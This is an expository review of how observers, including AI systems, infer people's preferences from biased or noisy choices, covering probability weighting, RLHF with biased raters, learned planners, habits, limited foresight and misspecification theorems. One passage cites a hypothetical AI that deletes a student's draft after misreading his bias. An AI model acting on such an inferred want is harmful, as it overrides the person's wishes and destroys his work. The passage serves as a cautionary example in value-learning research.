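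u > w(0.10) + [w(0.99) − w(0.10)] · u and w(0.10) > w(0.11) · u.

The first holds if u is above 0.68 and the second if u is below 0.95, so the two choices no longer contradict each other and together place the utility of $1 million between those values.

But the correction assumes that the weighting is a mistake. Savage, who decided that his own answers had been wrong, would have welcomed the correction. Allais would have replied that a sensible person may give a small risk of ending up with nothing a weight greater than its probability, and that a helper who removes the weighting removes part of what the person wants. Prospect theory describes the choices equally well whether or not the weighting is a mistake.

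### Which weighting does the umbrella woman have?

Her log-odds of taking the umbrella are −1, 1 and 2 when she thinks rain has probability 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so they don't lie on a straight line. Suppose that she weighs probabilities, treating a chance p of rain as w(p) and the chance of a dry day as 1 − w(p). This is different from having a false belief. She would still say that rain is 90% likely, and would still expect it on nine such days out of ten, but she acts as if the probability were something else. The logit formula becomes

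log-odds of taking it = λ(a + b) · w(p) − λb.

Two corrections each remove the inconsistency completely but give different values of a:b. If she treats 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, the three points lie on a line with slope 5, which gives λa = 3.5 and λb = 1.5, so a:b is 7:3. If she treats them as 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, the points again lie on a line with slope 5, but λa and λb are both 2.5, so a:b is 1:1.

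Every other ratio is possible too. Rearranging the formula gives

w(p) = (log-odds + λb) / (λa + λb).

Pick any positive a and b, and make λ large enough that λb is more than 1 and λa is more than 2. All three weights then lie between 0 and 1, and they rise with her belief because her log-odds do. For example:

| a:b | λa | λb | Weight on 0.1 | Weight on 0.5 | Weight on 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
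| 9:1 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 7:3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1:1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1:9 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The last row describes someone who minds carrying an umbrella nine times as much as being caught without one, and who reacts to a 10% chance of rain as if it were 86%. Nothing in the umbrella table is evidence against this description, though we may find it hard to believe. An observer can't estimate the probability weighting from the table and then use that estimate to correct the same table.

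Published average weights don't fully explain her decisions. With Tversky and Kahneman's formula for gains, the weights on her three chances of rain are 0.19, 0.42 and 0.71. A straight line requires the first step between weights to be twice the second, but here it is smaller. Applying the formula to the chance of a dry day implies weights on rain of 0.29, 0.58 and 0.81, which are closer to a straight line but still don't fit one. She must either weigh probabilities unusually or have some other bias as well.

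The observer therefore has to measure her weighting with other choices. One way is the trade-off method, which Wakker and Deneffe introduced in 1996 and which, according to Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, measures utility reliably even when people weigh probabilities. Suppose she is indifferent within each of these pairs of bets:

- £10 if it rains and £8 if it doesn't, or £20 if it rains and £2 if it doesn't
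- £20 if it rains and £8 if it doesn't, or £35 if it rains and £2 if it doesn't

Let w be the weight she gives to rain. The first pair implies that w · [u(20) − u(10)] = (1 − w) · [u(8) − u(2)], and the second implies that w · [u(35) − u(20)] equals the same right-hand side. So the step from £10 to £20 is worth as much to her as the step from £20 to £35, whatever w is. The observer can repeat this to build up her utility function for money, and can then infer w for each probability from her choices among other bets.

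To apply those weights to the umbrella, we have to assume that she treats a chance of rain the same way when deciding what to carry as when betting. Biases may not be that stable. Several papers have claimed that loss aversion depends on context and disappears when the stakes are small. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, reply that these papers define loss aversion in a way that may confuse it with other effects, including probability weighting. An umbrella is a small stake, so whether loss aversion persists at small stakes would affect how an observer should correct her choices.

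### When a bias is informative

A person with a bias we know exactly can reveal more about her utility function than a rational person can. Suppose one action is worth θ to someone and the other is worth 0. A perfect maximiser always takes the first action, whether θ is 1 or 10. A logit chooser takes it more often when θ is larger, so if we know her precision, we can infer θ from how often she takes it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) use a case like this to prove that we can sometimes determine the reward function completely from a logit chooser's behaviour when we could learn nothing about it from a rational person's behaviour.

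Systematic biases can help for the same reason, if they make behaviour vary more with what the person wants. In one of their examples, a rational person always walks around a hole in the ice to reach a large reward, whether or not she values a smaller one nearby. A short-sighted person takes the smaller reward, but only if she values it, so her choice shows whether she does.

Chan and colleagues tested eight departures from rationality in simulations, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function to check the inferences against. They created 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions in each, and gave the observer the correct planner. With the longest records (30 actions), seven of the eight biases, each at its best setting, led to better inferences than rationality did. The exception was a version of prospect theory's treatment of gains and losses. Strong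 optimism helped most, followed by a distorted sense of control over chance events and then logit noise. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four equally likely values for how much the driver cares about speed. The table converts their scores into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the observer ends up giving to the true value:

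| How far ahead the driver plans | Typical probability given to the truth |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% |
| 5 steps | 44% |
| 7 steps | 25% |

The observer starts by giving each value a 25% probability. Watching the most far-sighted driver reveals almost nothing more, because that driver merges between two cars no matter how much they care about speed. The short-sighted drivers also merge if they care little about speed, but they swerve off the road to overtake if they care a lot.

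These results apply to limited records of decisions in a fixed environment. If an observer knew a consistent person's complete decision rule for simple gambles, the observer could already infer the person's utility function except for its unit and zero point, so a bias could add nothing. A bias also helps the observer only if it is described precisely. When Chan and colleagues gave the observer the standard noise model for a person with a systematic bias, the observer's inferences could be worse than its initial guesses.

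### Biased ratings of language models

Developers face a practical version of this problem when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose between pairs of responses, and the developers fit a reward model to those choices, usually assuming logit choice with the same precision for every comparison. If people systematically prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model will learn to give that kind of answer higher scores.

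In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and most judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to reduce the influence of such judgments by giving every comparison its own precision. A second language model estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the person's choice, and the precision is

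λ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k · (θ − D))).

Here θ is the value of D at which precision drops to one half, and k controls how sharply it drops. Both were chosen by trying different values on a separate set of questions.

Suppose three raters prefer the feminist bank teller and one correctly prefers the bank teller. If every rater has a precision of 1, the best-fitting reward for the correct answer is 1.1 lower than for the wrong one. Now suppose k is 10, θ is 0.5, and the judge gives the three biased choices D = 0.9 and the correct one D = 0.1. Each biased choice then has a precision of 0.018 and the correct one has 0.982, so the best-fitting reward for the correct answer is 3.6 higher. The method mostly ignores the biased choices. Unlike the correction for prospect theory, it doesn't estimate what those raters would have preferred without the bias.

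Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke 29 different biases, with training data that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with a fixed precision answered correctly less than 2% of the time. With adjusted precision it answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. On a second, much smaller set of questions, adjusted precision produced 49.2% correct answers, compared with 9–10% for fixed precision. The 8.3 percentage point improvement over the model before this training was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

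The precision in this method comes from outside the choices. It has to, because the umbrella table fits any ratio between 1:1 and 9:1 if we may set the precision of each row freely. A judge that knew which rows to distrust would narrow that range, but the method depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. Compared with fixed precision, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also helped the judge by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which its verdicts were systematically backwards, and reversing those verdicts.

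The biased ratings were simulated, so real raters may be harder to correct. The questions also had correct answers, so Horter and colleagues could tell which ratings were biased and whether the training had worked. They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and defend the method by limiting it to biases psychologists have long studied. In the Linda problem, a judge can use the laws of probability to tell who is mistaken, but if a woman leaves her umbrella at home when there is an even chance of rain, the judge would need to know what she wants before deciding whether to distrust her choice.

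## Can the bias be learned together with the utility function?

A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. An observer who wrongly assumes that he discounts the future hyperbolically might conclude that he enjoys long nights of writing. An AI system that drew this conclusion might delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show the danger of assuming the wrong bias.

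Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn both the planner and the rewards from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone can't determine both, so they needed extra assumptions.

### What has to be assumed

Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. Together with a preference for simple planners, this assumption counts against a planner that just lists what the person does in each task. But it doesn't rule out that the person pursues the opposite of what she wants, because she could do that in every task. Shah and colleagues therefore also assume either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

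An invented example shows how known wants help. Suppose that when the umbrella woman chooses between two buses, she wants only to get to work sooner. She takes the faster bus 73% of the time if it saves two minutes and 88% of the time if it saves six. Suppose also that she takes an option more often the more she gains by it, and that she makes the same mistakes with umbrellas as with buses. Then we can convert each percentage in the umbrella table into minutes:

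- 27% at a belief of 0.1 gives 0.1 · a − 0.9 · b = −2
- 73% at a belief of 0.5 gives 0.5 · a − 0.5 · b = 2
- 88% at a belief of 0.9 gives 0.9 · a − 0.1 · b = 6

All three equations hold if a is 7 minutes and b is 3 minutes, so a:b is 7:3. The error model from the buses fits all three rows, which logit choice couldn't do.

The signs of a and b also come from the buses. If she secretly enjoys long bus rides, both signs change and she wants to get wet, so we make a normative assumption when we claim to know what she wants from a bus. For a real person, this kind of assumption is most plausible in tasks with an agreed goal, such as winning at chess, although a father may lose to his daughter on purpose. The other weak point is the assumption that her bias is the same for umbrellas as for buses. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task,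 because they use different rules of thumb. How someone errs at chess may reveal little about how they err in choosing a career, where a helper needs much more to learn what they want.

The alternative assumption doesn't require the observer to know anything the person wants. The observer starts with a rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. A planner that pursues the opposite of what the person wants could fit equally well, but it is far from the starting point, so small adjustments are unlikely to reach it. *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a forum essay, points out that this assumption is weaker than noisy optimality. It adds that without any such assumption, the method would probably infer the negative of the true utility function.

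### A planner that can learn

Shah and colleagues used a neural network called a value iteration network as the planner. It takes a map and a reward for each square, and returns the probability of each move from each square. The network has the same structure as value iteration, an exact planning algorithm that repeatedly updates the value of each state by adding the immediate reward of the best action to the value of the state it leads to. Unlike the algorithm, the network has adjustable weights.

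The network is differentiable, so we can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would affect the predicted moves. If the rewards are known, a program can adjust the weights until the predictions match a person's behaviour, so that the network models how that person plans. The program can then hold the weights fixed and adjust the rewards to infer what the person wants.

For the version with known wants, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. For the other version, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then inferred rewards for 8,000 tasks, and finally adjusted the network's weights and the rewards together.

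Each task was a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty and moves sometimes slipped sideways. Five of the simulated walkers had a bias: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence or underconfidence. The overconfident walker underestimated the chance of slipping and so walked too close to penalties. A sixth walker was optimal, and each of the six also had a noisy version.

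Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally with the rewards it had inferred and measuring how much true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The first four methods in the table use the network, while the last uses an exact planning algorithm that doesn't adapt to the walker.

| Walker | Assume optimal | Assume logit | Learn, some wants known | Learn, start near optimal | Exact planner |
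|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Noisy only | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming a fixed one when both methods used the network. But for the short-sighted and overconfident walkers, it did no better than assuming they acted optimally. Shah and colleagues suggest that these walkers still ended up at the best square, and knowing where that square is may be enough to score well.

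They concluded that the benefit of learning the bias was "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network. That is true of the six walkers without noise, for which the exact planner always had the highest score, including for the five whose biases it ignored. But it failed badly on some of the noisy walkers, and its average over all twelve is lower than either learning method's.

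Without the near-optimal start, training the weights and rewards together produced inferred rewards that earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet in new grids with the same rewards but different walls, this version predicted 72.4% of the optimal walker's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimal. (High accuracy is difficult because several moves are often equally good.) The exact planner predicted only 25.7%, although its inferred rewards were the best. A model that predicts people's behaviour well may therefore be very wrong about what they want.

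Shah and colleagues thought AI systems would need a middle ground between learning everything from data and using what is known about human biases. The approaches below specify more of the planner in advance and learn the rest.

### Habits

The logit model treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe someone who can take any of three routes to work on foot. Route B is the shortest, but she takes route A four days in a row. If we know that she wants a short walk, the logit model still predicts route B for the fifth day, because her earlier choices don't affect its prediction.

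Laidlaw and Dragan apply the logit formula to whole decision rules instead of single actions:

P(h) ∝ e^(λ · V(h)),

where V(h) is the total reward that someone following the decision rule h can expect. Rules that serve her wants better are more probable, but she draws a rule once and keeps it. Each observed action then makes some rules more likely and others less, so after four days on route A the model predicts route A.

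The difference could be very large when we don't know what someone wants. Suppose we think there is one chance in a thousand that a woman wants to get wet. On a rainy morning, someone who wants to get wet leaves her umbrella at home with probability 0.95, and someone who wants to stay dry does so with probability 0.05. We then see her leave it on ten rainy mornings in a row. If her choices each morning are independent, the odds are about six billion to one that she wants to get wet. If she instead has a fixed habit, drawn once with the same probabilities, the ten mornings count as a single piece of evidence, and the odds are about 53 to 1 that she wants to stay dry. But if her habit is fixed and she does want to get wet, watching her for a thousand more mornings won't help us find out.

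Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on records of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks work together to make soup. The logit model predicted the players' actions no better than chance in any of three kitchens. Their model did nearly as well as one trained on far more data to imitate people, although it adapted to each player within a game of under three minutes. In most of the recorded actions, the player did nothing ("stay"). When Laidlaw and Dragan excluded these, the logit model did better but still predicted less accurately than theirs.

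They assumed that the reward function was known, and left inferring it for later work. An observer who knows the person's complete decision rule could use their formula in reverse, favouring utility functions on which that rule scores well compared with other rules. This would count against the idea that the woman wants to get wet, but only because the formula assumes that better decision rules are more probable.

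### Habit or taste

*Inverse Decision Modeling* tries to make the learned planner easier to understand by describing it with a few meaningful numbers, such as how flexible a person's decisions are, how much surprise they tolerate, and how optimistic their beliefs are. It separates how people form beliefs from how they act on them, since either can be faulty. When the beliefs are known, only how the person acts on them remains to be learned.

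In its main example, a person maximises expected reward minus a set of penalties. One penalty grows as her decisions depart from a default way of acting. With that penalty alone, her umbrella choices follow

log-odds of taking it = d + λ · [p · a − (1 − p) · b],

where d is the log-odds of her default and λ is larger when departing from it costs her less. Logit choice is the case where d is zero.

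The line through the first two rows of the umbrella table runs from −1.5 when she is sure of a dry day to 3.5 when she is sure of rain. It follows that λb = 1.5 + d and λa = 3.5 − d. The observer has two numbers and three unknowns:

| How often she takes the umbrella by default | d | a:b |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | −1 | 9:1 |
| 50% | 0 | 7:3 |
| 73% | 1 | 1:1 |

If a woman often takes her umbrella, she must care a lot about staying dry if she is forgetful and leaves it by default, but she needn't care nearly as much if she is nervous and takes it by default. To decide between these explanations, the observer has to fix either the default or the utilities, and can then learn the other. *Inverse Decision Modeling* makes this choice explicit by separating the factors the analyst imposes from those the analyst learns. In healthcare, one of its intended uses, an analyst could take the doctors' goal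 as given and measure how they fall short of it.

### Limited foresight

Some mistakes happen because a good option is hard to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the route to the orange star becomes harder to work out, without getting longer, she goes to the blue star. Logit choice can't explain this, because under that model difficulty affects her choice only if it changes what an action is worth. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) instead lets her precision vary with the situation. But if the precision can vary too freely, her choices don't determine what she wants, as with the umbrella table.

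Jacob and colleagues suppose that she searches a limited number of steps ahead and then acts on the best option she has found. The observer doesn't know how many steps she can search (her budget), so it assigns a probability to each possible budget and infers these probabilities together with the rewards. A helper who knew that her budget was small could give her a hint, such as "turn right", instead of sending her to the blue star.

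In a test with simulated walkers who looked between 1 and 20 moves ahead, the method inferred these budgets almost perfectly. It predicted 44% of the walkers' moves, compared with 20% for the logit model. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards, so the budgets were easier to infer than the rewards. The test conditions were also ideal, because the walkers used the planner that the method assumed.

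In a test on human chess players, Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone wanted to win. They first learned the value of positions from about six million moves, then inferred the budgets separately. Stronger players had larger budgets, as did players with more time per move. The method's accuracy was 44.2%, barely higher than the 43.8% of a rival model of search. The budgets appear to measure something real, but because the players' goal was assumed, the test can't show that the method can infer unknown goals.

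*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) concerns biases in what people pay attention to. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) infers both the rewards and the foresight of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. The method learns one reward function shared by several planners that look different distances ahead. A second network then estimates how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

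On episodes left out of the training, the method that infers foresight correctly predicted 65% of actions on the road and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. Measures based on the inferred foresight also correlated with self-reported anxiety and impulsivity. But the inferred rewards were consistent with those from the standard method, so the improvement seems to have come mostly from the planners. Better predictions don't establish that the rewards are right, as the simulated walkers showed.

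Limited foresight can make some reward functions easier to tell apart. Two reward functions that differ by potential shaping lead a far-sighted person to the same choices. Kim and colleagues show that if a person adds up rewards over only n steps, the amounts that shaping adds don't fully cancel, and the remainder depends on where she ends up. Suppose the woman who likes her cottage and dislikes driving is in the city and considers only today. She stays there if driving has a reward of −1, but goes if setting out for the cottage has a reward of 8. A far-sighted woman would go in either case. However, if we see a woman set out and don't know how far ahead she looks, we still can't tell which reward function she has.

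### People who are still learning

Habits and limited foresight can persist for years, but some mistakes disappear as people learn what they like. A film fan may try several genres before discovering that she prefers thrillers. An observer that treats her early choices as noise around a fixed taste, or as the result of a fixed bias, will misread them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer from an agent's choices alone while the agent is still learning how rewarding each option is.

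In their first model, they assume only that her average regret shrinks towards zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, her total regret over T choices is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T. The observer can then do almost as well as she does by guessing the first time and afterwards recommending whatever she chose last time. The guess adds at most 1 to its regret and the later recommendations repeat her choices, so its total regret is at most 1 + f(T).

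The observer can learn from this which option is best, but not by how much. Someone who watches a thriller every night might like no other genre, or might like all genres equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can make the average error in the inferred rewards shrink to zero.

In their second model, she is a logit chooser who acts on her current estimates, and these approach the true rewards over time. The observer treats the proportion of times she has chosen each option so far as its logit probability, and works out the rewards from that. Suppose that she chooses between thrillers and documentaries, her precision is 1, and thrillers are really worth 1 more to her. For the first hundred evenings she thinks they are equally good, and after that she knows the truth. If her choices match these probabilities exactly, the observer's estimates are:

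| Evenings observed | Share of thrillers | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0 |
| 200 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 71% | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 73% | 0.99 |

The early evenings count as much as the later ones, but they make up a shrinking share of the record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general bound on the total error. The bound depends on how fast she learns and is weaker when she rarely chooses some of the options. It is still a conjecture that an observer can match a logit learner's choice probabilities at a similar rate.

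These results are mathematical and were not tested in experiments on people. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also note that logit choice is a poor model of human limits, because a perfect logit chooser has to know the exact value of every action.

The guarantees also depend on her behaviour improving. The man in the earlier example wants only one drink early in the evening, but wants a second after finishing the first. An observer who assumes the man is learning what he likes will trust the later choice. If the alcohol has weakened his judgment, the earlier choice is the better guide. Knowing his beliefs would not show which choice to trust, because they are the same both times.

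## How far off is the answer when the model of the person is slightly wrong?

Every model of a person's errors leaves something out, and nobody can measure her beliefs exactly. These flaws are tolerable if small mistakes about how she decides lead only to small mistakes about what she wants. Researchers have proved that this is true under some assumptions but not under others.

### A misread belief

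Suppose that a consistent woman starts taking her umbrella when she thinks the chance of rain is 0.3, so a:b is 7:3. The observer measures her beliefs with a questionnaire that reads 0.1 too high. He therefore thinks she switches at 0.4, and infers a ratio of 6:4, or 3:2. The same misreading does more damage for someone who acts on small risks:

| True switching point | True a/b | Inferred a/b |
|---|---|---|
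| 0.05 | 19 | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

A helper who trusts the 3:2 ratio and uses an accurate forecast will wrongly leave the umbrella at home when the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.4. If a is 7 and b is 3, each of these mistakes loses her 10p − 3, which is at most 1. With forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average loss is 0.05 per morning. Doubling the error in the questionnaire would make the loss four times as large, because the helper would make twice as many mistakes and each would be twice as bad on average.

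If the helper uses the faulty questionnaire too, there is no loss. It reads 0.4 when she believes 0.3, so the helper still hands her the umbrella at the right point. The mistake does harm only when someone combines the inferred utilities with different beliefs from the ones used to infer them.

### Which mistakes are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong error models still lead to the right answer. Let f be the planner that the observer assumes and g the one the person really has. If her reward function is r, the observer sees the decision rule g(r) and looks for a reward function r̂ such that f(r̂) = g(r). Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

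- Whenever f(r₁) = g(r₂), the reward functions r₁ and r₂ are equivalent.
- Whenever f(r₁) = f(r₂), they are also equivalent, so the observer would get the right answer if f were correct.
- Any decision rule that g can produce, f can produce too.
- f and g are different.

They use two meanings of "equivalent". Under the weaker one, two reward functions have the same best plans. Under the stronger one, they rank all plans in the same order, including the bad ones. The answers for the three most common planners are:

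| Assumed planner | Departures that leave the best plans right | Departures that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | None | None |
| Logit choice | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A different precision |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A different weight on randomness |

The perfect-maximiser model is so fragile because it assumes the person never makes mistakes. If the woman ever takes her umbrella when she would be better off leaving it, the observer has to conclude that the two actions are equally good.

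The logit choice model tolerates much more error. An observer who assumes it will correctly identify the best action in each situation even if the person's mistakes follow a quite different pattern, provided she chooses each wrong action less often than the best one. The woman who overlooks the umbrella behind her door fails this condition. The observer can rank all plans correctly only if the person's choices follow the logit model with the same precision in every situation. He can be wrong about what that precision is, because this error only rescales the inferred rewards, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

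In the maximum causal entropy model, the person maximises her rewards plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. For a single decision this gives the same formula as logit choice, but in a sequence it makes her value options. Suppose one street has one restaurant worth 2 to her, and another has ten restaurants worth 1 each. With a weight of 1 on the bonus, she values the second street at 1 + log 10, or about 3.3, and chooses it 79% of the time. An observer who assumed she was a logit chooser would conclude that she prefers the food on the second street.

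These answers stay largely the same if we restrict which reward functions the person might have, as long as the third condition still holds, meaning that the assumed planner can produce her decision rule from one of the reward functions we allow. The umbrella woman's choices violate this condition because the same a and b have to explain all three rows of her table, and no logit chooser with fixed utilities and precision could produce those rows. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about the ratio we infer.

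### Slightly wrong about patience

The observer must also know how much the person discounts the future and what she expects each action to lead to. Skalse and Abate proved that if he is wrong about either, he can't be sure of finding the best plans. The result for discounting applies to any planner unaffected by potential shaping. The result for expectations applies to any planner unaffected by how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes when the average stays the same. All three planners in the table meet both conditions. Skalse and Abate added that if the observer is nearly right, the plans he finds will presumably be similar to the best ones, but they left that case for later work.

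When Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, came back to it, they found that there is no such guarantee. They first needed a way to measure how far apart two reward functions are. Ordinary distance doesn't work, since doubling every reward changes no decisions but moves the function a long way, while a tiny reward function and its opposite are close together but disagree about everything. Their measure, called STARC, has three steps:

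1. Among all the reward functions that differ from the given one only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average, take the smallest.
2. Rescale it to length 1.
3. Halve the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all plans the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. A reward function that ranks all plans equally is 0.5 away from any that doesn't. If we apply the last two steps to just a and b, the ratios 7:3 and 3:2 are about 0.09 apart. STARC distance is useful because it limits regret, the loss from optimising the wrong function. As a share of the gap between the best and worst plans, this loss is at most a fixed multiple of the distance.

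Skalse and Abate proved that if the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, the inferred reward function can be at least 0.5 from the true one. An invented example based on theirs shows how. On her way home, a woman can go straight there, or go to the market first and home from there. Compare two reward functions:

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Going straight home | 1 | 1 |
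| Setting out for the market | 0 | 180 |
| Going home from the market | 0 | −200 |
| Total for the market route if β = 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for the market route if β = 0.89 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the first function is the true one and her discount factor is 0.89, so she goes straight home. An observer who thinks the factor is 0.90 can't rule out the second function, because at 0.90 both functions make going straight home better by exactly 1. But a helper who adopts the second function and plans with her real factor of 0.89 will send her to the market. (If the helper also plans with 0.90, it will send her straight home, just as the faulty questionnaire did no harm when the helper used it too.) An observer who was wrong by only 0.001 could make the same mistake if the rewards were 1,800 and −2,000.

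Mistakes about what she expects can do the same. In Skalse and Abate's example, someone walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to take her right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 for a step to the right on slippery ground. On firm ground, where she always moves the way she intends, the first function rewards that step and the second penalises it. An observer who doesn't know which kind of ground she thinks she is on could infer the opposite of what she wants.

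They also proved that no continuous planner, including logit choice, guarantees a good answer when the observed choice probabilities are slightly off. A woman who barely cares about her umbrella might take it 50.1% of the time, and with the opposite tastes she would take it 49.9% of the time, so a tiny error in the percentages reverses what we infer. Skalse and Abate say this case alone isn't very worrying, since few people have reward functions so close to zero. But excluding small reward functions doesn't help, because potential shaping can add large rewards that cancel out, like the 180 and −200, while leaving the preferences tiny.

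### When a better model gives a better answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they also started with a bad case. Suppose a person picks a point between 0 and 1, and her taste θ determines whether she prefers low or high numbers. She chooses according to the logit model, except that when θ is almost 0, she greatly overrates the points in a very small interval around 1. The interval is so small that she hardly ever picks a point in it, so the logit model describes her choices almost perfectly. But if the one choice the observer sees falls in that interval, he will conclude that she loves high numbers when she prefers low ones.

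Hong and colleagues prove that someone can construct a bias like this for any set of observed actions and any assumed model, if the actions lie on a continuous scale. They consider such a bias unlikely in practice, because it has to fall exactly on the actions the observer happened to see. An observer who knew the whole decision rule would also see how rarely she chose anything in the narrow range of actions that the bias affects.

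To rule out such cases, they assume that only one setting of the reward function's unknown numbers, θ, fits the data best, and that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in θ. Strong log-concavity means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the graph curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. The fit then gets steadily worse as we move away from the best θ. Under these assumptions,

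expected (error in θ)² ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the assumed model predicts her choices when it has the true θ. It is the average, over her choices, of the logarithm of their true probability divided by the probability under the model.

For example, let b and λ both be 1, and suppose we watch the umbrella woman only when rain has even odds. If the true value of a is 3.20, logit choice predicts that she takes the umbrella 75% of the time. She actually takes it 73% of the time, so we infer that a is 2.99, an error of 0.21. Here D is about 0.001 and c is about 0.047, so the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.21, almost exactly the error we made. If she took her umbrella 99% of the time, c would be about 19 times smaller, and the maximum error would be much larger for the same D.

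Strong log-concavity can also fail for natural behaviour. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a small maze that breaks this requirement, because going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

They also derive limits on D for people with the wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about what their actions do. The limits are very loose for patient people. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.97 for the person and 0.98 for the model, the limit on D is 500. In their experiment with similar numbers, θ had to lie between 1 and 4, so the squared error could not exceed 9.

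The experiments are more reassuring. In three 8-by-4 grids, simulated walkers could head for a distant goal with a reward of 3 or stop at a waypoint with a reward of 1, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. Some walkers underestimated this error rate, and others were too short-sighted. The observer had to infer the goal's reward, assuming that the walkers were logit choosers with correct beliefs and the right amount of patience. The error in his estimate grew less than proportionally with D. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. There, the observer had to infer the pad's location from simulated players who either misjudged how strongly the engines pushed or were still learning the game.

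Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a simplified version and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The observer first assumed nearly optimal play, and the researchers gradually mixed more of the imitation into that assumption. As the mixture came closer to real play, the observer inferred the pad's position more accurately, with no sudden large errors.

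This is rare evidence from human data with a known right answer. But the researchers improved the model by mixing in the true behaviour, which no one can do without knowing how people would play for each position of the pad. A model can also predict well without finding the right rewards, as Shah and colleagues showed with simulated walkers.

### Which theorem applies?

The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because they cover different reward functions. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, and one bad pair is enough to break the guarantee. With the wrong discount factor of 0.90, the two functions in the market example fit the woman's choices equally well, and the fit doesn't change as we move from one to the other. So c is zero, and Hong and colleagues' formula gives no limit on the error. Their assumptions exclude such pairs.

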